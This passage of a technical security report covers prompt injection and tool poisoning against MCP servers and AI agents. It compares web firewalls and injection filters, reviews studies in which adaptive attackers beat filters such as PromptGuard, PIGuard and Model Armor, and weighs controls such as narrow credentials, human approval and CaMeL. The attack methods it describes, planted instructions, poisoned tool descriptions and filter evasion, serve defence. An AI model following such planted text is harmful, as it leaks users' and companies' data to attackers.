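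Fortinet's guide is unclear about tool arguments and tool results. It says that FortiWeb inspects all argument values, but then "specifically" names only `location`, the argument in the specification's weather example. It also says that signature detection can find malicious instructions in tool outputs, but the poisoning setting lists only tool descriptions, tool parameters and prompt content. An operator who wants to protect callers from a planted delivery note should test FortiWeb with a harmless imitation of one before relying on it.

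By default, FortiWeb logs a violation and lets the message through, so an operator has to change the setting to block anything. Operators can also exempt tools that cause false alarms. The exemption is tied to the tool's name, so it would presumably still apply if someone later poisoned the tool's description. The guide gives no recall or false positive rate. It also doesn't mention the July revision, so operators who have moved to that version should check that Fortinet supplies the matching schema.

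### What other vendors offer for MCP

The maintainers' proposal lists ten WAFs that can apply rules to headers, including those from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Cloudflare and Akamai. Header rules are a general feature of WAFs, so the list doesn't show that any of them can detect a poisoned tool description.

| Product | What it can do with MCP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fortinet FortiWeb | Check calls, tool descriptions and prompt templates | Documented |
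| Cloudflare WAF | Apply rules to the new MCP headers | Documented |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Score the text of tool calls | Unknown, as the launch announcement doesn't mention MCP |
| Akamai WAF | Find SQL injection in tool arguments | Demonstrated by Akamai |
| Akamai's "MCP-aware intelligence" | Help to find MCP traffic and apply controls to it | Announced without technical details |
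| WAFs from AWS, Azure, F5, Imperva, Barracuda and Wallarm, and the open-source ModSecurity | Apply rules to headers | Listed by the MCP maintainers, inspection of MCP text not checked |
| Google Model Armor | Support for MCP messages | Not checked |

Akamai's phrase comes from Zavodchik and colleagues, who work there. They don't say which MCP fields its products read or whether they inspect replies.

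### The Generative Application Firewall

An operator who wants all of these protections may need several products. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) propose combining the protections in one product in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*. All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, an AI security company.

The proposed firewall would have five layers. The network layer limits traffic, and the access layer checks who the user is and which tools they may use. The syntactic layer checks for malformed or encoded input, including SQL injection. The semantic layer analyzes the meaning of a single message, and the context layer checks for attacks that develop over a whole conversation. The firewall would also intercept an agent's tool calls and filter the results before the model reads them. It could block a whole message, remove a phone number from a reply, or stop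 a stream partway through.

The proposal allows the firewall to be placed in several positions, and the choice determines how much context it has. A firewall between an application and its models and tools could compare the user's question with the calls that follow and detect when an assistant sends one server's data to another. A firewall in front of a public MCP server would receive only the requests and replies. The conversations take place in other people's assistants, so the context layer would have no conversation history to analyse.

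Vendrell Farreny and colleagues argue that a WAF can't protect MCP traffic because it evaluates each request separately, doesn't handle streams and can only allow or block. This describes traditional WAFs better than current products. FortiWeb parses MCP streams, and Cloudflare's customers can use injection scores in rules that count requests over time. The paper makes a stronger point about the context of a conversation. It describes the layer that tracks this context as the hardest to build and expects that it will often need another language model to read the history. This would add delay and cost and give the attacker another model to influence.

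### Servers that outsiders can't inspect

A company may want to check a server's tool descriptions before letting its staff connect. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tested how often an outsider can do this. The sample was all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, which hosts MCP servers and runs a directory of them. Of the 179 servers, 76 were reachable. Of these, 63 (82.9%) required a login before showing their tools, six failed to connect properly and seven were open to inspection.

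An automated scanner rated all seven open servers safe. With so few servers, that result is statistically compatible with a poisoning rate of up to about 35%. Sohail's main conclusion is that logins improve security but also stop outsiders from scanning for poisoned descriptions. He suggests a public, signed log of every version of a server's tool descriptions, which anyone could check without logging in, but this is only an idea so far.

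The conflict is less serious for a company that can get an account, because it can log in and scan the tool list before letting its staff connect. A gateway on the company's side would also receive the same list as the staff, whereas a hostile server could show a public scanner a harmless one.

Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 reachable servers (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. This puts Cloudflare in a good position to inspect MCP traffic, but it doesn't mean its AI firewall checks any of those servers, since each customer decides which products to use. The share depends heavily on the sample. All 56 reachable servers from Smithery used the same domain, so they are probably all on the same network. If that network is Cloudflare's, only nine of the other 20 servers were on it. Without the Smithery servers, Sohail's concentration index, which adds up the squares of each network's share,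 would then fall from 0.736 to about 0.28. That is still just above 0.25, Sohail's threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Most of the logins also come from Smithery, which places its own login page in front of the servers it hosts. Of its 56 reachable servers, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the other 20. The overall rate of 82.9% therefore doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found no authentication on 41% of a much larger sample. The paper should also be read with caution because Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner, and credits an earlier study to "A. Doe", which looks like a placeholder.

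### Did the July revision make attacks invisible?

Kale wrote in September that companies that don't adapt to the July revision will inherit "attack surfaces your network-layer tools can't see". He draws on Pik's *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (2026), which her employer, Backslash Security, published two months before the final specification. Backslash sells software that runs on users' machines, and Pik concludes that only such software can detect the new threats. Akamai, which sells network filters, also describes new risks in the revision but recommends blocking attacks before they reach the server. Each company's conclusion favours its own products, so the specification is a better guide.

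A firewall can read handles, the identifiers that have replaced sessions, when they are sent to a remote server. Model Context Protocol describes handles as "ordinary tool arguments", so they travel in the body of a web request. Pik says that a handle inside an AI conversation can't be inspected at the network layer. This is true while the handle stays in the conversation, or if someone copies it into a support ticket, but a thief has to send it to the server to use it.

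Misuse is hard to recognise because a stolen handle looks the same as a legitimate one. A firewall could record which access token first received a handle and block other tokens from using it, but it would have to identify which fields contain handles. The server already has this information, so checking there is simpler. The old session IDs could also be stolen, and Zavodchik and colleagues count their removal as a security improvement because an attacker who obtained one could impersonate the user.

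Servers can also give the client a record of an unfinished task, which the client returns when the task continues. Pik warns that an attacker could change a payment amount in such a record. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a malicious client could alter the record to bypass authorization checks. The altered record passes through the firewall, which may be unable to detect the change without the original. The server can sign the record cryptographically and reject any version that fails the signature check.

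Pik's concern about files has little to do with the revision. The revision deprecates Roots, a feature that tells a server which folders it should use, but Roots will keep working for at least 12 months, so Pik is wrong to say that it "no longer exists". Roots was also never a strong barrier, because the server had to ask for the list of folders and could read others if the operating system allowed it. The incident in Pik's main example, in which an agent read 340 files while preparing a usage report, happened under the old protocol. A network firewall can't see a local program reading local files under either version of the protocol.

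The claim is most convincing for MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server supply a form or dashboard for the AI application to display. A hostile server could imitate the application's own login window and collect the user's password. Pik says none of this touches the network, but if the server is remote, the application has to download the page from it, according to Model Context Protocol. A firewall that inspects replies could therefore scan the page's code. It would miss scripts the page loads from other sites, unless a filter on the user's side checked that traffic too. Messages between the page and the application then stay inside the application, where no network firewall can see them. If the user clicks a button that calls one of the server's tools, the call goes back over the network, but the firewall can't see what the button looked like or what the user thought it would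 do.

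## How filters perform against attackers who adapt

The detection rates given so far for AI firewalls come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attack texts written without the tested filter in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a text, sees the result and revises the text.

A static test measures how well a filter handles attacks already in circulation, such as phrases that people copy from a forum. It is a poor predictor of how the filter will handle a thief who is willing to spend an afternoon attacking one shop's refund assistant. Developers train detectors on collections of known attacks, and the texts in a static test often resemble that training data, but a thief can write text that doesn't.

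### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the system under attack. Applied to a filter, they look like this:

| Access | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The detector's internal calculations | Anyone who can download the detector |
| Scores | A number for each text, such as 35 on Cloudflare's scale | The operator, or another customer of the same product |
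| Outcomes only | Whether a request got through, and any reply | An outsider facing a firewall |

An attacker with full access to the filter can calculate which changes would make a text look less suspicious. An attacker who sees only the filter's scores has to try the changes, but can tell whether each one helped even while the filter still blocks every attempt. An attacker who sees only whether a text was blocked can't tell if it barely failed or was nowhere near passing.

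An outsider facing a firewall normally has outcomes only. Cloudflare's injection score, for example, goes to the operator's rules and not to the sender.

### Twelve defences, four of them filters

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences in October 2025. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

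Four of the 12 were filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, a small classifier called PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. The team tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated tools. The attacker can plant text in what a tool returns, like the delivery note in the shop's order record. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as sending an unauthorised email.

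The automated attack was a search in which a language model wrote new attempts based on a selection of earlier ones and their results. The program tried each new attempt on the protected agent, and a second model rated it from 1 to 10. The program could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 cases. It also received the detector's verdict and confidence score for each text, which an outsider facing a firewall would normally lack, so the results describe a better-informed attacker than most operators will meet.

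| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts until success | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |

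The medians are for Gemini and exclude cases where the search never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues write that the attack's success rate exceeded 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor with Gemini, but in their detailed results they report exactly 90% for two of the three.

PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped very little even before the attacker adapted. With Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no filter, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. Only PIGuard went from a perfect result against the fixed attack to a poor one against the adaptive attack. The fixed attack used a single template, so the other filters might have done better against a different set of texts.

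A static test on GPT-5 Mini would have made every filter look perfect, because the fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a filter. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 56% with Model Armor, so that filter gave a real but limited benefit. The figure for Protect AI was 81%, but the team left out some of the attack tasks for this filter. The 81% and 75% therefore cover different cases, and the higher figure doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker.

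The filters also made the attacker work a little harder. The median successful attack on Gemini took 13 attempts without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. But Protect AI and PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large resources, because security researchers customarily assume that an attacker knows the system and has the means to study it. They did not set out to measure how hard each filter is to beat. Their 90% figure is evidence that a filter can fail against such an attacker, but it does not predict how many attacks on a shop would succeed.

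### Five hundred people without scores

The same team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers didn't tell participants which agents had a defence, and the feedback described in the paper doesn't include detector scores.

As a group, the participants beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search had only one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Attackers therefore do not need scores if they can watch the agent at work.

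However, most individual submissions failed. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0% against GPT-5 Mini on its low reasoning setting. Without the filter, the rates were lower, at 9.3% and 0.6%. A filter that only blocks texts can't make them more persuasive, so participants may have first practised on the unprotected version of the same task. Many also kept submitting after they had succeeded, because the shortest working text won a bonus. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often a single attempt works.

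### Attacks that saw only the agent's behaviour

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 comparison in which the attackers were closer to an outsider's position. The adaptive attackers knew how each defence worked and could see what the agent did, but had no access to its internal calculations. The comparison covered seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

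The two averages come from different sets of cases. The static test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Part of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. The average also covers several kinds of defence, of which only PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers.

The results for those two filters allow a better comparison. The table shows the average success rate across all attacks of each type, again on Qwen3-4B.

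| Defence | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

All three adaptive figures come from the same 40 cases, so the choice of cases can't explain why they are so close. PIGuard stopped nine in ten of the static attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it did no better than no filter against adaptive attacks. The difference between 32.1% and 33.8% is four successes in 240 attacks. The pattern was similar on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where adaptive attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time with no defence, 13.8% with PromptGuard and 18.8% with PIGuard.

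The two filters made little difference even though these attacks were weaker than the search that Nasr and colleagues used, which succeeded in at least 75% of cases on every model without a filter. Both models are small, so the percentages may not apply to the larger models behind commercial assistants.

The studies found different effects of PIGuard on ordinary tasks. He et al. found that Qwen completed 63.9% of them with PIGuard and 61.9% with no defence, while in the other study PIGuard cut Gemini's completion rate from 74% to 39%. Both studies used AgentDojo's tasks, so the models or the filter's settings may explain the difference. An operator would have to measure the effect on their own system.

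### Are firewalls all you need?

PromptGuard and PIGuard check a tool's output without access to the user's request. A filter that has the request can look for text that doesn't fit it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, the Sanitizer, in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. It is a language model that receives the user's task and a tool's result, and rewrites the result without anything that appears to be an injected instruction. A second model, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary private data from the arguments that the agent sends to its tools. In the paper, "firewall" means a language model placed between an agent and its tools, not a WAF.

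In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o as the agent, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 57.7% of the time with no defence and never with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer also lowered the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks from 83% to 74%. The Minimizer alone cut attack success to 18.2%. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer didn't improve security on this test, and it reduced the completion rate to 58% because the Minimizer sometimes removed information that the task needed.

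The team called this "perfect security" on the existing benchmark, but then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages, using only AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The first stage used a fixed attack from the benchmark, and the second used seven new templates that rely on deception. In the third, a language model given knowledge of the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, based on the defence's responses. Each later stage covered only the cases where the previous one had failed. The team also ran the same attack on PromptArmor, another group's filter.

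| Filter | Benchmark's attack | Added by new templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

The seven templates were fixed texts, so most of PromptArmor's failures appeared without an adaptive attacker, and a static test with newer texts would have found them. Adaptation mattered more for the Sanitizer, where it accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

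Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the Sanitizer is strongly robust. It did much better than PromptArmor, but attacks still succeeded in three cases out of ten after only a few revisions, so an attacker has little reason to give up. The answer to the question in the paper's subtitle is therefore no, judging by the team's own results.

The study also shows that a faulty benchmark can exaggerate how often an attack succeeds. Another test suite, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

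A WAF in front of a public MCP server could not apply the Sanitizer's method, because the user's request stays in the host. The method suits the host or a gateway with access to the conversation.

### PromptArmor and WARD

Two filters do withstand adaptive attackers, according to their developers. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to find injected text in a tool's result, and deletes it before the agent reads the rest. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless results. Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged 28.4% of harmless results in the same test, which fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that agents completed far fewer tasks with it.

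The PromptArmor paper tests its filter against adaptive attacks using AgentVigil, a program that writes attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. AgentVigil ran against agents protected by PromptArmor, and its five best templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases.

That result is weaker than it looks. The same five templates succeeded only 37.0% of the time against agents with no defence, while templates tuned on undefended agents reached 70.5%, so the search had settled on attacks that were mediocre even without a defence. PromptArmor may be hard to beat, or the search may have been poor at beating it, and the test results are consistent with either explanation. AgentVigil's templates also had to work across many cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search could write a new text for each one.

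Two other teams have since attacked PromptArmor with much more success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported a success rate of 75.5%, and Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, reported an average of 92.2%. Neither team repeated the original test, and both were comparing PromptArmor with a filter of their own. A different guard model could also account for some of the gap, since PromptArmor missed 15.7% of the fixed attacks in Shi and colleagues' own test when it used GPT-3.5. Even so, both teams, using different attacks, found success rates more than 200 times the original 0.34%, which makes it hard to maintain that PromptArmor withstands strong adaptive attacks.

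WARD is a filter for AI agents that browse the web. It reads the user's task, a page's code and a screenshot, and decides whether the page contains an injection. Its developers trained it on about 177,000 examples and then against an attacker that learned from its own failures. Each time the attacker found texts that got past the filter, the developers trained the filter on them and started another round.

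They then tested WARD with the same kind of attacker on websites it had not seen before. The attacker could see the filter's reasoning, which an outsider could not, but had at most ten attempts per case. It succeeded in between 3% and 6% of cases. Ten attempts is a low limit. In Nasr and colleagues' study, half of the successful attacks on PIGuard with Gemini took 46 attempts or more, so a limit of ten would have hidden most of PIGuard's weakness.

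A second test used PIArena, another team's framework, with 1,700 cases of question answering, summarising and similar text tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD, compared with 92.2% for PromptArmor and 92.1% for PromptGuard. This is the better evidence for WARD, because its developers had not trained it on that attacker or those tasks. It also addresses a concern that He and colleagues raise about training on generated attacks. When they trained a model on texts from one automated attacker, the success rate of a family of attacks missing from the training rose slightly, from 25.7% to 30.7%. WARD's training seems to have been broader than that.

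WARD did this with few false alarms, flagging about 0.25% of harmless steps in a test with 802 browsing tasks. But both adaptive results come from Cao and colleagues themselves. PromptArmor's record is a reason to wait until independent researchers have tried to break WARD before relying on those results.

### Commercial firewalls and MCP traffic

These five studies tested only one commercial filter, Google's Model Armor, and not the detectors from Cloudflare, Akamai or Fortinet. None of the studies sent its attacks through a web firewall as MCP messages. Their figures can't be applied to those three vendors' products, which may use better or worse models.

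AgentDojo's tool results are the same kind of text that an MCP server returns, so there is no obvious reason to expect a detector to do better on MCP traffic. It might do worse if it can't parse MCP messages.

An operator who wants a figure for a particular product will probably have to commission a test. The report should give the number of attempts per case, the feedback the attackers received, and the attacks' success rate with the filter switched off. Without that last figure, a filter can appear to stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

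### The argument from retries

The results from adaptive attacks support a general argument against relying on a filter. An attacker who fails can try again, and each refusal gives some hint of what to change. Some of the texts the attacker could send will pass the detector and steer the model. If these premises hold, a persistent attacker will eventually find such a text, and one success may be enough to steal a password or a customer database.

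A short calculation shows how much retries could matter. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a filter and the model behind it together stop 95% of attempts, so that *p* is 5%. The chance that 14 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the attacker has about a 51% chance of at least one success. After 45 attempts, that chance is about 90%. If only 1% of attempts succeed, as in the competition with GPT-5 Mini and PromptGuard, the attacker needs 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance and 230 to reach 90%.

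It is unrealistic, though, to assume that attempts are independent. A detector usually gives the same text the same score every time, so resending it doesn't help unless the model's response varies. Successive versions of one idea tend to fail for the same reason, and some targets may be impossible to compromise however often the attacker tries. But an attacker who learns from earlier attempts has a better chance with each new one. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumption of independence. The average chance of success on the first attempt is 5% in the first three rows and also in the last, where the attacker starts learning after that attempt.

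| Assumption | Success within 14 attempts | Success within 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a separate 5% chance | 51% | 90% |
| Half of all targets are out of reach, and each attempt on the others has a 10% chance | 39% | 50% |
| The attacker repeats one text, and the filter and model always respond the same way | 5% | 5% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt | 82% | Over 99% |

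The search in Nasr and colleagues' study looks like a mixture of these. Many attacks succeeded within a few dozen attempts, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the search would have succeeded in more than 99% of cases within 100 attempts. In the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, it had succeeded in only 69% after 800 attempts. Some scenarios were much harder for the search than others, although people eventually succeeded in those too.

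### Can the attacker keep trying?

Rate limits slow attackers but don't lower the chance that any one attempt works. If an operator allowed each account five suspicious requests a day, 45 attempts would take nine days and 800 would take more than five months. That would deter someone seeking a shoe discount, but it would matter less to a thief who wants a company's customer records or who can open several accounts.

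Account bans are stricter. Suppose the operator closes an account after three blocked requests, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. An attacker then has about a 14% chance of succeeding with each account and needs 15 accounts for a 90% chance overall. That is a serious obstacle if opening an account requires a bank card or a contract, but not if it requires only an email address.

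Honest customers would also lose accounts. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages at random, about 8% of customers who sent 100 such messages would reach three blocks. In practice, the false alarms would fall mostly on a few people, such as students who ask about well-known attack phrases.

Many exposed MCP servers have no login and therefore no accounts to close. Their operators can only block network addresses, which attackers can change.

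Neither measure works well against indirect injection. If an attacker plants text in a delivery note, the request that triggers the filter comes from an innocent customer's assistant, so a ban would punish the customer. The operator would have to trace the note to whoever wrote it and limit that person instead. Indirect attackers are at a disadvantage, though, because they often can't see whether an assistant has read the text or what happened next. The competition participants and automated attackers in these studies saw the result of every attempt.

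Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. At a 5% success rate, an attacker fails 19 times on average before the first success, and each block could alert the operator. Somebody might notice 19 blocks on a server with little traffic, but at the shop with a million requests and a 1% false positive rate, they would be hidden among almost 10,000 false alarms.

### What a refusal teaches

Hiding the scores makes attacks harder. According to Nasr and colleagues, an attacker who saw only whether each attempt succeeded would be searching almost at random, because they couldn't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Operators should therefore keep scores out of error messages and replies.

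But an outsider often gets more than a yes or no answer. A chat assistant's reply shows how the model understood the text, and a block message such as Cloudflare's request to rephrase is also a hint. The operator could send the same neutral message for every failure, but that would leave honest users unsure what they did wrong.

The experiments suggest that hiding a detector's scores gives modest protection. The human participants succeeded without seeing scores, and PIGuard gave no measurable protection against attackers who could see only what the agent did. Attackers can also download Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, so one who knows which detector an operator uses can score any text without sending the operator anything. A closed product such as Model Armor keeps its scores better hidden, although its customers can still see how it rates their own texts.

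### Do texts exist that pass the filter and steer the model?

This premise has the most support. Every filter in the five studies failed at least once in its adaptive tests, although WARD came close to having no failures. Nasr and colleagues observe that many of the successful texts were neither obviously harmful nor open attempts to override the user's instructions. A detector could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless texts. The forged refund procedure on the shop's wiki is an extreme example of such an attack.

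The premise fails for fields with a strict format, such as a five-digit order number. Fields that let honest users write more freely also give attackers more ways to write an attack that works.

Filters trained on similar collections of attacks are likely to miss similar texts, so adding a second filter helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two filters that each let through 5% of attacks would together let through only 0.25%, and an attacker would need 277 attempts for an even chance of getting past both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, but they give no separate success rate for the combinations.

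Text that gets past the filter must also steer the model, and some models are much easier to steer than others. Without a filter, the adaptive search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, but against GPT-5 Mini in only three quarters of cases. Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool descriptions almost never worked on Claude Fable 5. If a filter let through 5% of attacks and the model followed only 1% of those, an attacker would need almost 1,400 independent attempts for a 50% chance of success.

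The five studies can't show how close current models come to this, because they tested only small open models and agents from 2025 or earlier. Attackers can also now use much stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the attacks in the search that beat Model Armor.

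## Controls that work when the filter misses

A model that uses a read-only database account cannot delete data through it, whatever instructions an attacker injects. Controls like this don't need to recognise an attack, because they apply to every request, hostile or harmless. They limit who can call a tool, what the tool can reach and where data can go.

Suppose the shop runs an MCP server for its analysts, with a tool called `run_query` that accepts any SQL command. The server has a public address and no login, and it connects to the database with the administrator's credential. A stranger can therefore read customers' records, change prices and delete the order history. An injection detector is little help, because the stranger's SQL can look exactly like an analyst's. Wiz found a similar tool on a business intelligence platform, where anonymous callers could list every connected database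 and run any query.

### Logins and permissions for each tool

A login stops requests from people without an account, but it doesn't limit what account holders can do. With only a login, warehouse staff who have access to the server can delete the order history. The server therefore has to check on every call whether the caller may use that tool. Wiz accepts that a public server may show its tool list to anyone, provided that running the tools requires permission.

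The operator has to create accounts, close those of people who leave and update the permissions whenever a tool changes. The checks also fail if the server gets the caller's identity wrong. PortSwigger describes servers that accept a session ID as proof of identity, so anyone who obtains the ID gains that user's access. An OAuth token can identify the user who approved it, but if a company's assistants all share one token, the server "has no way to know which user initiated" a request. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* applies that description to servers in general, which is too broad.

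With both checks in place, only analysts can call `run_query`. But an analyst's assistant may read planted text and then call the tool with administrator privileges.

### Credentials limited to the caller's rights

A server is a "confused deputy" when it uses its own broad rights on behalf of a caller who has fewer. Corgea, a security company, applies the term to MCP servers. The shop can replace the administrator's credential with one that can only read the tables analysts need. Planted text then can't make the assistant delete orders or read the payroll. The narrower credential also limits the damage from SQL injection flaws that nobody has found yet.

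This is harder for a server that customers use, because a database rarely has an account for each customer. Either the server has to restrict every query to the logged-in customer's records, or the database has to enforce that restriction on each row. According to Corgea, the MCP specification forbids the shortcut of accepting a token issued for another service and forwarding it there, because this bypasses the other service's usage limits, logs and permission checks.

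A narrow credential doesn't prevent misuse of the rights the caller has. In the GitHub demonstration, the assistant published private data using only the user's own access. The shop's analysts are allowed to read customers' addresses, so their assistants can still leak those addresses.

### Strict arguments

The shop could replace `run_query` with narrower tools, such as one that accepts only a five-digit order number. An attacker couldn't use that field to inject SQL or commands, or to pass instructions to a model behind the tool. The drawback is that an analyst with a new question may have to wait for a developer to write another tool.

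An argument can match the required format and still make a request the caller isn't authorised to make. There are only 100,000 five-digit order numbers, so a script could try them all if the server doesn't check who owns each order. Strict formats also don't suit free-text fields or `run_query`. If the analysts keep that tool, the main protection has to be the read-only account.

### Limits on outgoing connections

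The database server needs to reach the database and very little else. If the network blocks its other outgoing connections, server-side request forgery fails even when a redirect hides the destination from the server's own checks. Clients need protection too. According to spinchange's notes on the protocol's guidance, clients must block private network addresses when a server sends them the location of login information, since a malicious server could send an internal address.

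These limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an assistant's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A tool for reading arbitrary web pages can't be limited to a short list of sites.

Data can also leave through a permitted destination or in the reply to a stranger who calls an open tool. Even if the shop's server were blocked from the internet, an analyst's assistant could still read addresses through it and email them through another server, so the host would also have to restrict the email tool.

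### Pinned tool descriptions

A host can pin tool descriptions by comparing them with fingerprints of the approved versions. Pinning detects rug pulls, so it would protect the shop's analysts if someone took over their server and rewrote its descriptions. Invariant Labs' scanner MCP-Scan supports pinning, according to *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026).

Every legitimate update also triggers a review, and Schneider says that few users inspect what changed. Pinning doesn't help if the first version was already poisoned, and it can't detect a server that changes its code but keeps its description. For example, a tool that saves files could start sending copies elsewhere, and the fingerprint would still match.

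### Human approval

A person who has to approve an assistant's actions can stop one that every other control permits, such as emailing customer records to an unfamiliar address. Approval helps against prompt injection because the person may have information the model lacks, for instance that the shop never hired the auditor named in a refund procedure.

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts were probably harmless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence, because participants refused only 13.6% of them. A blog post by Hyrax adds that the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier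 is also a filter, and it missed the other 11%. Anthropic published the comparison to support making the classifier the default.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an assistant proposes, and infers that developers read plans more carefully than individual prompts. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the shop would do better to ask an analyst to approve the rare export of customer data than to approve every query.

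### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Even with these controls, an analyst's assistant can misuse its permitted access after reading a planted instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides work between two language models and an interpreter. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts or summarises information from untrusted text but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

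If an analyst asked for a summary of recent complaints for the head of customer service, a simplified plan might look like this:

```python
complaints = run_query("SELECT text FROM recent_complaints")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these complaints", complaints)
send_email(to="service.head@shop.example", body=summary)
```

Suppose one complaint tells AI assistants to send the customer list to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the complaint, so it can't add that step. The quarantined model reads it and may write a misleading summary, but it can't send email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such designs with parameterised queries.

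An attacker might also try to change a value in the plan. If the plan looked up the recipient's address in the complaints, a planted address could redirect the email without adding a step. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies, which could block any recipient whose address came from a complaint.

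### What CaMeL guarantees

The basic guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new branch. Protection against altered values also depends on the policies.

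CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Even an honest user can break this assumption by pasting in text from an attacker. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state that direct prompt injection and tool poisoning fall outside the guarantee. So when a model behind an exposed tool treats a stranger's message as the user's request, CaMeL doesn't protect it from that stranger. A narrow backend credential still limits what the stranger can obtain.

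The interpreter has to track every influence on a value, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives examples of influences that CaMeL misses. Suppose a plan changes a setting only if a complaint contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the setting keeps its old value and its "trusted" label, even though the complaint determined the outcome. A policy that relies on the label could then allow a call it should refuse.

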